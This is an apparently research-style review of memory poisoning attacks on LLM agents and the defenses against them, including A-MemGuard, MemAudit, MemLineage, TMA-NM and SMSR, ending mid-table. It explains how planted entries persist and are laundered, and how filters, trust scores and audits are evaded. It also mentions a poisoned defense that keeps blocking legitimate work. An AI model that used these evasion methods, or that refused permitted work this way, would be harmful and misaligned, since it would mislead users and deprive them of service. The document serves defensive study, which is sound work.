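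Better models may still solve much of the problem. Developers could train them to doubt any fact about the user that comes from a web page, however harmless it looks. Researchers can measure whether this works by running the same tests on each new model. The attackers in those tests should know about any warning and be able to revise their texts after each failure, as they could with Haiku 4.5. Researchers should include false facts that come without a request to spread them, and report separately how often the model saves, retrieves and acts on them. They should also count how often it refuses to save something the user wants.

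The number of attempts matters too, because a single success can affect many later sessions. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of being saved to memory, 100 attempts would give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. The optimistic view would be much stronger if successive models saved fewer ordinary-looking false facts under repeated attack, without rejecting genuine ones. If only the obvious attacks became less successful, agents would still need a defense that doesn't depend on the model noticing something wrong.

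## The view that stored entries should be inspected and audited

Supporters of inspection argue that these attacks are easier to investigate because they persist, even though persistence also makes them dangerous. A poisoned entry outlasts the session that planted it, so an investigator can read it, compare it with other entries, or delete it and see whether the agent behaves differently. A separate program or a person can also find an attack that the agent's own model misses. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls for audits that cover many sessions, because an entry written in one session may cause harm in another.

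Inspection also requires memories that people or programs can read. Lin and colleagues point out that an auditor can check a text summary or a link in a graph against its sources. But the MemT-1.0 system stores memories by adjusting a matrix of numbers, so to correct a false fact, an auditor would need evidence linking particular adjustments to what the system later recalls.

### Scores and filters

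Inspection can begin before the system stores an entry. The security company Forcepoint describes agent memory as a trusted database that attackers can exploit without stealing a password, and it proposes giving each new memory a risk score. According to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the system could then reject a high-risk entry, quarantine it, ask the user about it, or store it marked as untrusted.

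OWASP has released Agent Memory Guard, a tool that screens every read and write between an agent and its memory store. Vectorize, which sells its own memory product, says in *How to Prevent AI Memory Poisoning* that the tool looks for wording typical of prompt injection, leaked secrets and personal data, changes to protected entries, and entries of unusual size. The tool also keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the memory, which no longer matches if anyone alters the text. A fingerprint could expose an attack like MemoryTrap, in which a script overwrote memory files without going through the agent. It would not by itself expose a false preference saved by the agent's own memory writer, because that is an ordinary write.

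Other filters look for statistical oddities. A common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A garbled string scores high, but a fluent lie may score no higher than the truth.

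Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, tested such a filter on an agent that answered questions about health records. The filter discarded any retrieved entry with a perplexity above 10,000, then any whose score was more than one median absolute deviation above the median of its batch. The second rule would discard about a quarter of a symmetrical batch even if nothing in it were poisoned, because about half of any batch lies more than one such deviation from the median. With the filter in place, the AgentPoison attack still succeeded in 98 to 100% of cases.

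A trained classifier did little better. The attack succeeded in 91 to 100% of cases, and in one configuration the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 83% to 19%. However, this classifier was weak because it read only the first 25 tokens of each entry and the researchers had trained it on harmful prompts in general rather than on poisoned memories. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which stronger detectors, based on advanced language models, still missed 66% of poisoned entries.

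Sunil and colleagues tried combining several signals into one trust score, which they used to moderate what went into memory and filter what came out. But when a language model assigns trust scores, attackers can get a perfect score by adding a justification to a malicious instruction, as Promptfoo's *Agent Persistent Memory Poisoning* reports. Justifications are easy to write, and the model can't verify them from the text alone.

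A score assigned once may also go out of date. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, stores a verifier's judgment with each entry and uses it, along with the entry's performance record, to rank, merge or retire entries over time. It outperformed the best rival memory system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, as well as a version that filtered entries only once. These tests involved the agent's own mistakes rather than attacks, so they support repeated checking in general but do not show that it stops poisoning.

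### A-MemGuard: comparing memories at retrieval

A note telling an agent to deal with urgent-looking emails first seems sensible, but it can mislead the agent when the inbox contains a phishing message. Wei and colleagues therefore judge a memory by the reasoning it leads to in a particular task. Their defense, A-MemGuard, assumes that most retrieved memories are harmless and will lead to similar conclusions, while a poisoned one will lead to a different conclusion.

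For a request q, the software retrieves K memories, four in the main tests. The model then reasons from each memory separately, and the software reduces the result to a path ρᵢ, a chain of entities and the relations between them. With P standing for the full set of paths, the software keeps only the memories

M_valid = {mᵢ : S(ρᵢ, P) ≤ τ}

where S measures how far a path departs from the others and τ is the largest departure allowed. In the version behind the main results, a language model takes the place of the numerical score. It reads all the paths, writes a consensus plan, and decides whether each path is consistent with that plan.

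The software saves each rejected path as a "lesson" in a separate store. Before the agent acts, the software compares the agent's plan with the lessons and has the model revise any plan that resembles one. This is meant to break a cycle in which the agent saves a bad decision and later treats it as a precedent.

The researchers used AgentPoison to attack two agents, one for health records and one for general-knowledge questions. They ran the tests with GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with two retrieval methods, DPR and REALM. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded from start to finish.

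| Model and retrieval method | Health records, no defense | Health records, A-MemGuard | General questions, no defense | General questions, A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 | 36.2 | 36.0 | 23.3 |
| Llama, DPR | 100 | 36.2 | 48.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 | 12.8 | 28.2 | 18.0 |
| Llama, REALM | 100 | 6.4 | 53.8 | 34.4 |

The reduction of over 95% claimed in the abstract is much better than most of these figures. It matches a different measure, the rate at which poisoned entries got through retrieval, which fell from 100% to about 2% or less in the health-record tests. An entry the agent never receives can't mislead it, so it is unclear why the full attack succeeded much more often than poisoned entries got through. Some of the counted successes may be ordinary mistakes, or the two rates may cover different cases.

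A-MemGuard cut the average success rate of MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only talks to the agent, from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. Having a language model clean up the retrieved memories reduced the rate only to 57% and 60%, respectively. A-MemGuard's accuracy on ordinary health-record questions was 10 to 12 percentage points lower than with no defense in two of the four configurations, and it used about twice as many tokens.

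The method depends on most of the retrieved memories being harmless. With Llama and DPR, the attack success rate on health records fell from 42% when the software retrieved two memories to 4% when it retrieved eight. Retrieving more memories doesn't help if the additional ones are planted too, as in Sunil and colleagues' small store. The method also needs related true memories to compare against, and there may be none for a false preference.

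An attacker could also try to plant enough entries to form a majority. In the large *Zombie Agents* store, just under half of the retrieved entries were malicious, but copies of one instruction agree with each other, while the other entries may cover many different topics. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few entries but fails against one that floods the store with consistent forged entries. The paper promotes a competing defense, but this failure follows directly from how A-MemGuard works.

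Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* responds to coordinated attacks by examining the metadata of a batch of retrieved entries as well as their content. An attacker who controls a few accounts or a data feed may write entries that look unrelated but were stored in a pattern that suggests coordination.

A-MemGuard's lessons persist and affect later decisions, which could leave them open to an attack like the one described in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026). That attack targets a different defense, which writes a new security policy after each attack it observes. The attacker supplies a genuine attack, and the defense responds with a policy that keeps blocking legitimate work. The policy also stops the original attack, so it appears to be working.

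### MemAudit: tracing harm to an entry

In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has already done something harmful. They try to identify which stored entries caused the harm, so that the operator can remove those and keep the rest.

Suppose an agent sends an invoice to an unfamiliar outside address while it has five memory entries in its context window. The auditor repeats the task five times, removing a different entry each time. The auditor has to simulate the tools, or the agent might send the invoice again. The harm score is 1 if the agent sends the invoice to an outside address and 0 if it doesn't. An entry's influence is the original score of 1 minus the score without that entry.

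| Entry removed | Harm score without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| A: The user likes short emails | 1 | 0 |
| B: Invoices go out on the 30th | 1 | 0 |
| C: Accounts are copied to an outside auditor | 0 | 1 |
| D: Sarah handles travel | 1 | 0 |
| E: The user signs with a first name | 1 | 0 |

Only the removal of C stops the act, even though C reads like a routine business rule. In general, for a request q* that led to a harmful output y*, the influence of a memory is

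I(mᵢ) = h(q*, y*) − h(q*, y₋ᵢ)

where h is the harm score and y₋ᵢ is what the agent produces without mᵢ. MemAudit adds up the influence of each entry over all the harmful events.

A model can respond differently to the same input, so one replay per entry can mislead. If the agent sent the invoice in 60% of replays with all five entries present, removing a harmless entry would seem to stop it 40% of the time. With five independent replays per entry, the chance that the agent wouldn't send the invoice in any of them after a harmless entry was removed falls to 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

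The second part of MemAudit looks for entries that don't fit with their neighbors. The software links memories with similar meanings, and a language-inference model estimates how strongly each linked pair conflicts. The anomaly score is

A(mᵢ) = Σⱼ w(mᵢ, mⱼ) · sim(mᵢ, mⱼ)

where w is the degree of conflict and sim is the similarity. After scaling both scores to a common range, the software ranks the entries by

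D(mᵢ) = 0.6 I(mᵢ) + 0.4 A(mᵢ)

and removes those at the top. If entry C had a scaled influence of 1 and an anomaly score of 0.5, its total would be 0.8. An outdated but harmless entry that contradicts its neighbors, with scores of 0 and 1, would get 0.4. MemAudit scores every entry before it deletes any, so the order of deletion doesn't affect the result.

Tan and colleagues tested it on two agents that they had attacked with MINJA. The first agent answered multiple-choice questions, and the planted memories made it shift its answer to a wrong label whenever a question contained the word "food". The second agent shopped on a simulated site, and the planted memories redirected requests for a toothbrush to a particular product. An attack on this agent counted as a success only if it bought that product. Planted entries made up 20% of the first agent's memory and 15% of the second's. The table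 shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before the audit and after each kind of cleanup.

| Task and model | Before | Influence only | Anomaly only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 0 |
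| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

Deleting the same number of entries at random left the attack success rates almost unchanged, so the gain comes from choosing the right entries. Combining the two scores works much better than using either alone, but the result is sensitive to their weights. When influence had a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded. An operator facing a new attack would not know the best weight in advance. The paper also gives no rule for how many entries to remove.

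The auditor in these tests also had more help than a real one would. MemAudit doesn't need to know which memories are poisoned, but for the questions, its harm score counted only the attack's wrong labels, and only when the trigger word was present. In the shopping test, it checked for a purchase of the attacker's product. A company investigating a customer complaint would have to work out for itself what counted as the same kind of harm.

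When planted entries are common, the method breaks down abruptly. At 25% of the memory, attacks on the question-answering agent succeeded 40 to 70% of the time after the audit, and at 50% they succeeded 90 to 100% of the time. The shopping agent went from no successful attacks at 15% to at least 80% at 24%. (In this series of tests, DeepSeek's rate at 20% was zero rather than the 10% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

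Removing one entry at a time can miss an instruction that has been copied. In the invoice example, if entry E repeated the instruction in C, removing either one would leave the other in place. The agent would send the invoice in all five replays, so every entry would have an influence of zero. The anomaly scores would also help less, because each copy would have a neighbor with the same instruction. Removing entries two at a time would find the pair in at most ten replays, but 50 retrieved entries would make 1,225 pairs, and the search would fail if there were a third copy. A copy outside the original five can also move into the retrieved results when the auditor deletes C. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory, or cleaning all of it, once poisoning becomes this dense.

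### What users can check themselves

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot let users view what they have saved, and OpenClaw and Claude Code keep memories in text files that anyone with access to the computer can open. This gives users some control, but only if they check the entries and recognize false ones. Users can detect a false entry about owning a dog or disliking an airline more reliably than any filter can. They may be less sure about a bank's transfer limit, which one MemGhost test case falsely raised to $10,000.

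The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) gives several reasons why a user might miss such a change. The assistant doesn't show the file edit in the chat, few people open the raw memory files, and an agent that runs on a schedule often sends no message. A notice when an entry is saved would help more than a list of stored entries, since the user still remembers what they asked for, but it does little good if nobody is there to read it.

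There is little direct evidence on how often people notice false entries. The MemGhost tests measured whether the agent's reply revealed the attempt, not whether a person read the reply and understood it. Microsoft says once an entry is in memory, the assistant treats it as a legitimate user preference. To spot a false entry months later, someone reading the list would therefore have to remember that they never expressed that preference. A record of where each entry came from would make false entries easier to spot.

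Attackers can also spread an attack over several entries. *MemIncept* uses a set of harmless-looking queries to create memories that together bias the agent, so a user who checks them one at a time may find nothing to delete.

Correcting an entry seems to help once someone has found it. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark, PASB, in which agents sometimes recorded a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied less on the claim in later sessions.

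### Entries that look ordinary until they act

The main objection to inspection is that an entry may not look suspicious until a particular request causes the agent to use it. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied this problem in 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks of four kinds: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. In an article republished by Stuff, the Regina researcher writes that backdoor triggers and slow drift could get past checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

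In some agents, the warning signs also grew at one stage and weakened at the next, before the attack took effect. A security team that saw the improvement might have stopped investigating. The article gives no detection rates, so it is hard to say how much checking the whole sequence would help, but the finding is a good reason not to clear an agent after one normal-looking session.

Supporters of auditing can answer part of this objection. An audit after harm doesn't need the entry to look suspicious, because the harm is evidence. In the invoice example, C stood out only when the auditor removed it. Delay doesn't prevent such an audit as long as the entry is still in the store and the auditor can reconstruct the request that triggered it.

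Some researchers want to use similar evidence before anyone complains. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to measure how much each retrieved memory changes the agent's behavior while the agent handles a request. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, looks at the order of tool calls. In agents that look up addresses through a visible memory tool, an attack could succeed only if the agent called that tool before sending an email. A monitor could watch for this sequence, but not in agents that load memories automatically, because they make no memory call to observe.

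None of this helps when nobody notices the harm, which may happen if a planted preference leads someone to buy a slightly worse product. Slow drift is difficult even for an attentive user, because there may be no single act to replay. Lin and colleagues note that a cluster of slightly biased memories can shift an agent's behavior long before any one entry would set off a safety classifier. MemAudit's harm score is always 0 or 1, so it is poorly suited to gradual changes.

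An audit also needs records of what the system retrieved. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that MemAudit may rank the wrong memories if those records are missing or if the sign of harm is unreliable. Rerunning the search can fill some gaps, but the store may have changed since the original search.

Even a correct diagnosis may not undo the damage, because agents build new memories from old ones. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent repeatedly distilled its experience into reusable skills, some of them harmful. Removing the original harmful skills restored little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them restored more, but not all of it, and the researchers could do this only because they knew exactly which skills were derived from the harmful ones. To do the same, an operator would need a record of how each entry was created, kept from the time the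 agent first wrote it.

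## The view that an entry's origin should decide what it may do

A false note about where to send invoices can read exactly like a true one, so some researchers conclude that a memory system should record where each entry came from and use that record to limit what the entry can authorize. An assistant could still read a note from a web page and mention it in an answer, but it couldn't use the note to decide who receives a payment.

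Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, offers a proof that inspecting text can never give a guarantee. The proof covers any fixed filter that checks only an entry and the current request. It assumes that for every request there is some fluent text similar enough for the search to return. The attacker writes such a text and adds one false claim, and the filter lets it through. This last step fails if the filter already has the right answer and can reject the claim, but filters rarely have it. In Sharma's tests, a filter that combined a keyword list, a randomness measure and a check for unusual content missed the attack in all 15 scenarios when the planted text imitated company policy.

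Using a language model as the filter doesn't remove the problem. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested a model that scored each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness. The strictest threshold stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate action. The strictest threshold that allowed every legitimate action let 25.9% of attacks succeed. No threshold came close to separating the two, though the test had only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate cases.

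### What a tag records

A provenance tag records an entry's source, such as a person, a tool or a website, and the channel through which it arrived. The channel is harder to fake because the software that fetches the text records it. A web page can claim to come from the finance department, but the tag will still show that the text arrived through a browsing tool. The tag also records when the entry was written, whether the user confirmed it, and its parent entries, which are the stored items that were in the agent's context when it wrote the new one. It can also include an expiry date.

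A trust label helps only if the attacker can't alter it. In MemLineage, a design released in May 2026, the writer's digital signature covers the label as well as the text, so changing the label invalidates the signature. The record also includes short fingerprints of the original source and of everything in the context window when the entry was written. An auditor can check a document against its fingerprint but can't reconstruct the document from it.

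Even a complete provenance tag doesn't show that an entry is true. In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. They found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain of provenance, and few systems reported to protect their records from tampering.

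### How the origin disappears

In Louck's example of laundering, a web page tells agents to send the customer list to an address whenever someone mentions backups. An agent saves this as a note in its own words and acts on it weeks later, when the user asks about backups.

The tags for such a case might look like this:

| Field | Web page | Agent's note, no history kept | Agent's note, history kept |
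|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Unknown website | The agent | The agent |
| Channel | Browsing tool | Memory tool | Memory tool |
| User confirmation | None | None | None |
| Parent entries | None | None | The web page |
| Trust | Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted |

Nothing in the third column is false, since the agent did write the note. The tag simply starts the history too late.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) reproduced this in a scripted test. In the first session, an agent summarized an outside company's document and saved the summary under the user's identity. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email. A system that checked signatures allowed the email because the summary's signature was valid. The MemLineage system blocked it because it had kept the summary's link to the document and so treated the summary as external content.

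### What cautious labels cost

The usual rule gives a new entry the lowest trust of anything it came from. If T is an entry's trust level, with higher numbers for safer sources, a summary s of entries e₁ to eₙ gets

T(s) = min(T(e₁), …, T(eₙ))

Louck traces the idea to K. J. Biba's 1977 work on secure computer systems, which held that unreliable information must never make anything else more trusted.

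The rule is safe, but a small share of untrusted entries can make most summaries untrusted. Suppose 5% of entries are untrusted and each summary draws on 20 independent entries. A summary stays trusted only if all 20 entries are trusted, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The other 64% of summaries lose their authority, often because of one entry. To keep 90% of summaries trusted, the memory writer could use only two entries for each. Summarizing summaries compounds the loss, so a summary of two 20-entry summaries with no entries in common would stay trusted only about 13% of the time.

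Real entries aren't independent. If most of the untrusted ones come from a few web research sessions, they will tend to end up in the same few summaries and affect fewer of the other summaries.

Lin and colleagues measured a similar effect in LinEra, a memory system that tracks sources so that it can delete everything derived from them. In LinEra, a memory's sources are all the text the memory writer was given when producing it. When the writer summarized whole sessions, forgetting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it worked from four turns at a time, forgetting 1% erased 3.8%, almost exactly the 3.9% expected if the four turns are forgotten independently (1 − 0.99⁴). The narrower summaries also scored slightly higher on question answering before anything was deleted. Deleting an entry is more drastic than distrusting it, but deletion and distrust spread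 through the same links. Writing narrower summaries may therefore be an easy way to make cautious labels tolerable.

### MemLineage: following the history

MemLineage tries to avoid unnecessary restrictions by passing on an "untrusted" label only when the parent entry really influenced the new one. It also restricts only sensitive actions, such as sending money or running code, so the agent can still read untrusted memories and use them in answers.

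Each approved writer signs entries with a private key. The software adds a fingerprint of every signed entry to a Merkle log, a record in which anyone can detect changes to old items. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original fingerprint in place.

The software then links each new entry to its parents and gives every link a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the text. MemLineage numbers its trust levels in the opposite direction from the formula above, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so the riskiest parent has the highest number. An entry c takes the highest number among the parents p whose links exceed a threshold τ:

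trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites if every link in the chain has a weight above the threshold τ. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate weights. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had in view, which brings back the problem of the 20-entry summary. Another uses a second model to estimate influence, but the estimates may shrink as the text changes. If they start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each rewrite, the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label stops there, and MemLineage marks the entry as trusted because it has no strong parent.

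When the agent attempts a sensitive action, a gate checks the memories that led to it. The gate can allow the action, refuse it, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again. It can also replace a single value. For example, if a planted to-do item supplied the recipient of a payment, the gate can use the recipient from a trusted bill instead.

In the main tests, MemLineage blocked all three kinds of attack, while signatures alone blocked one. Ouyang and Hou scripted the agent's behavior, so these results confirm that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure attack success rates on a live model. In small live tests of the two-session attack without a defense, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the harmful email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. Neither model sent it with MemLineage in place.

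The researchers also tested MemLineage on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, using an agent deliberately set up to trust what its tools returned. The attack succeeded in all six cases without a defense and in none with MemLineage. The agent finished the user's own task in only two cases when the harmful payment was simply refused, and in four when the bad values were replaced with trusted ones. But the trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers, so a real product would need another reliable source, such as authenticated invoices from a bank.

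Checking individual values can let an agent do much more of its work than restricting it whenever it has read something untrusted. Zha and Wang's taint rules are based on the second, broader approach. Ouyang and Hou constructed 13 cases that mixed trusted and untrusted text. A simple version of the broad rule allowed none of the actions the user wanted, while the value-level check allowed nine.

### Authority that rewriting cannot raise

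Louck's main criticism is that MemLineage still relies on the link between an entry and its parents, which an attacker can change. TMA-NM, the design Louck published in June 2026, instead assigns each entry an origin when it arrives, based only on the channel it came through. Content from the user or a trusted tool may authorize actions. The agent may use its own notes as information, and untrusted outside content cannot authorize anything.

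The design is meant to be non-malleable, which means that an attacker can't give an entry more authority by transforming it. If D(x) is the authority of entry x, then

D(f(x)) ≤ D(x)

for every transformation f available to the attacker. Louck considers three. In the first, the agent summarizes the planted text, and the summary inherits the lowest trust of its sources. In the second, a trusted tool repeats the attacker's text in its output. TMA-NM doesn't try to look inside the tool, and gives the output the lowest trust of anything that went in. In the third, the attacker plants the same claim in several places to make it look confirmed, but untrusted copies never count as confirmation, however many there are.

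Before a payment, the software checks whether an untrusted memory supplied the recipient. If not, the payment goes ahead. Otherwise, at least two independent trusted sources must confirm the recipient, or the user must approve that exact payment. The software checks only for untrusted memories, so it is unclear what restrictions apply to the agent's own notes, which are assigned the middle level.

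Louck checked the rule with TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and permitted steps. A program searched all 3,270 states the model could reach with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources, and found no violation. When Louck changed the rule to rely on content or derivation links, the program found an attack in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and then acts on it. Removing the origin labels assigned when entries are written also made an attack possible.

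To go beyond this small model, Louck had the program start from every state that met the safety condition, including those the system could never reach, and confirm that no single step broke the condition. Louck argues on paper that the result extends to any number of entries and sessions.

The result assumes that the software labels every channel correctly and that the attacker can't break the cryptography or control the user's approvals. It also assumes that paraphrasing can change an entry's text and derivation link but not its origin. The check therefore shows that the rule is safe if the origin survives rewriting. Keeping the right origin attached to text that passes through a real language model is a separate engineering problem. Louck acknowledges part of it: an agent might assemble an account number from several fragments in its context window, and the software might not connect the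 result to its sources.

In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defense, 47% against a system that followed derivation links, and never against TMA-NM. TMA-NM also allowed every legitimate action that had trusted confirmation. With Mem0, it cut the attack success rate from 50% to zero. However, Louck wrote simplified versions of the competing defenses for these comparisons instead of running the original systems.

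A smaller test on three models looked at what a link-based system should do when it can't tell where an entry came from. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last two give the percentage of legitimate actions allowed.

| Rule | Summary | Tool echo | False confirmation | Legitimate, clear origin | Legitimate, unclear origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
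| Follow links, allow if unsure | 78 | 74 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Follow links, refuse if unsure | 0 | 74 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The criticism of MemLineage is only partly fair. In its main tests, MemLineage used the simplest weights, which keep a link to everything the agent had in view, so an ordinary summary of a web page would stay untrusted. Louck's version assumes instead that summarizing breaks the link to the source. Louck also writes that legitimate information from untrusted sources has no way to support an action in MemLineage, although MemLineage's gate can ask the user.

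The criticism is stronger when a second model sets the weights, or when the agent saves a note without any recorded parent. In Ouyang and Hou's own tests, an attack could succeed in both situations. They offer a stricter mode that refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent, but it also blocks reminders that the user entered directly. Louck concedes that a link-based system with origin labels that can't be altered would be a version of TMA-NM, so the two designs are more similar than a reader would infer from the figures.

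### What SMSR certifies

Sharma's SMSR, also from June 2026, uses origin more narrowly. A trusted server uses a secret key to compute a tag from each entry's text, session and time, and the software later discards any entry without a valid tag. Someone who writes to the database without the key has at most a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing a valid tag. In Sharma's tests, attacks of this kind succeeded 93 to 100% of the time without a defense and never with the tags.

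Like the fingerprints in OWASP's tool, these tags don't stop laundering. When an agent saves a poisoned note through its normal memory writer, the server signs the note like any other. With tags alone, attacks by legitimate users still succeeded 93 to 100% of the time.

SMSR therefore adds a second step. It retrieves 20 signed entries, gives the model five of them at random, and repeats this until it has five answers. A judge model classes each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common verdict wins. If one of the 20 entries is poisoned, each draw has a 5 in 20 chance of including it. For a malicious majority, at least three of the five draws must include it, and the probability of that is

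Σᵢ₌₃⁵ C(5, i) × 0.25ⁱ × 0.75⁵⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.104

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of five. SMSR certifies this limit of 10.4%, which holds even if the model believes the poisoned entry every time it sees it. The limit rises to 40.2% with two poisoned entries and 68.4% with three. It is also much higher in a small store, reaching 41.5% for one poisoned entry among 11.

The certificate doesn't establish that any entry is true, and it means little unless something else limits how many entries an attacker can add. It also covers only outright majorities. Two malicious answers, two correct ones and one that is neither would produce a tie, which the software might settle in the attacker's favor.

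With one poisoned entry among the 20, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. Sharma then tested the harder case in which the attacker only talks to the agent, and the agent writes and signs the poisoned entry itself. There, SMSR reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. A version of A-MemGuard did at least as well against the single planted entry, with a success rate of 3.8%, but without a certified limit. The test scenarios also came with known correct and malicious answers, which a judge in a real company would not have.

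### When a trusted source is wrong

None of these designs checks whether information from a trusted source is true. TMA-NM protects against a compromised source by requiring more than one source. In Louck's tests, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never got a false value approved. An attacker with two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time, and requiring a third stopped the attack. Two sources that depended on the same provider were just as dangerous unless the software recognized the connection and counted them as one.

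But the requirement applies only to values that came from untrusted memory. A value that comes directly from a trusted tool needs no confirmation from a second source, so an attacker who controlled a company's supplier database could change an account number without triggering the check. Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk.

A label can also be wrong from the start. A system that labels text only by the channel it arrived through could mistake the prefilled marketing prompts that Microsoft found for the user's own words.

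MemLineage assumes that attackers can't steal a signing key, though its log would help an operator find the entries signed with a stolen key. In SMSR, anyone who takes over the signing server can create valid entries. Sharma recommends changing the key regularly, but each change invalidates all the memories signed with the old one. One advantage of SMSR is that it treats every signed entry alike, so a single false entry from a trusted employee gets no more weight than one from anybody else.

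### When an untrusted source is right

Lin and colleagues describe work by Karunanidhi (2026) in which plain false statements got past content screening. Penalizing untrusted sources more heavily could restore accuracy, but it could also exclude true evidence, such as a shop's new opening hours, which may be listed only on its own website.

MemLineage and TMA-NM avoid some of this loss because they restrict actions but not answers. The agent can report the opening hours from an untrusted page, with a note about their source. But false information can also reach users this way, and a planted preference for one brand can still skew a recommendation, which is all the companies in Microsoft's report wanted. Louck reports that bias in answers remained high under every defense tested, including TMA-NM. SMSR does try to protect answers, but it doesn't distinguish a signed note based on a web page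 from one based on the user's own words.

There must also be a way to raise an entry's trust, or useful outside information could never support an action. When Louck removed this option from TMA-NM, attacks still failed, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Two sources can confirm an entry only if they are separate organizations or systems with no shared supplier of data, such as a company's internal register and its bank. Louck doesn't know how often two such sources exist in practice. A personal assistant probably has none for a friend's new address, so it would have to ask the user.

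TMA-NM ties the user's approval to one tool, value and amount, and the approval works only once. This would defeat Rehberger's attack on Gemini, which relied on the user's "yes" to a different question. PerMIT, another design that Lin and colleagues describe, also requires the user to confirm an exact value for a particular tool. A machine-checked proof covers its use by a single person. Exact wording helps only if users read it, and those who get frequent requests could become used to approving them without looking.

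MemLineage leaves the decision to the operator, who can have the gate ask the user or look for a trusted value to substitute. SMSR has no levels of trust to raise, because an entry either has a valid tag or never reaches the model.

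## The view that agents should be allowed to write less

A planted instruction that never reaches storage can't return in a later session, enter a summary or spread to another agent. Supporters of write restrictions therefore want to bring the write rate close to zero, which would make the retrieve and use stages matter much less. Designs that track the origin of text let a stranger's text into memory and must keep its label attached through every rewrite, which is unnecessary if the text is never stored.

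*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends narrow rules about what an agent may store as the simplest first line of defense. It argues that ordinary prompt injections usually reveal their intent in the raw text, while memory attacks can send a much weaker signal, so defenses should operate where the agent writes rather than where text comes in. Lin and colleagues express write authorization as a condition on the whole memory M_t:

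for every m in M_t, src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1

Here src(m) is the source of entry m, ⊥ means the source is missing, and t_w(m) is the time of the write. auth has to come from a real check, not from a flag the agent sets to report its own approval. A system that stores nothing meets the condition, so Lin and colleagues also want evaluators to report how many legitimate writes the system accepts.

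Products apply such restrictions unevenly. Gemini generally doesn't save memories while processing untrusted content, although in Rehberger's test an ordinary reply from the user triggered a delayed write. According to their documentation, OpenClaw restricts loading an untrusted MEMORY.md rather than writing it, and Claude Code lets the agent write its own notes. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* reports that the coding assistant Windsurf called its memory tool without asking for approval when Rehberger examined it in 2025, so an injected instruction could go straight into memory.

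### No saving after outside content

The software can block an attack without judging any text if it stops saving memories once the agent has read something untrusted. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of this in *Trojan Hippo Bench*. They built a simulated email assistant and sent it one malicious email. The planted text stayed dormant through 100 harmless sessions, until the user mentioned a sensitive topic such as tax or health. The attack succeeded if the assistant then emailed all the personal details in the user's message to the attacker.

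The researchers tested two restrictions on writing to memory. One stored only the user's own messages, and the other saved nothing more from a session once the assistant had opened the inbox. An automated search tuned the attack to each restriction and type of memory. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate with Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed by the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task, both in percent.

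| Memory | No restriction | User's messages only | No saving after inbox use |
|---|---|---|---|
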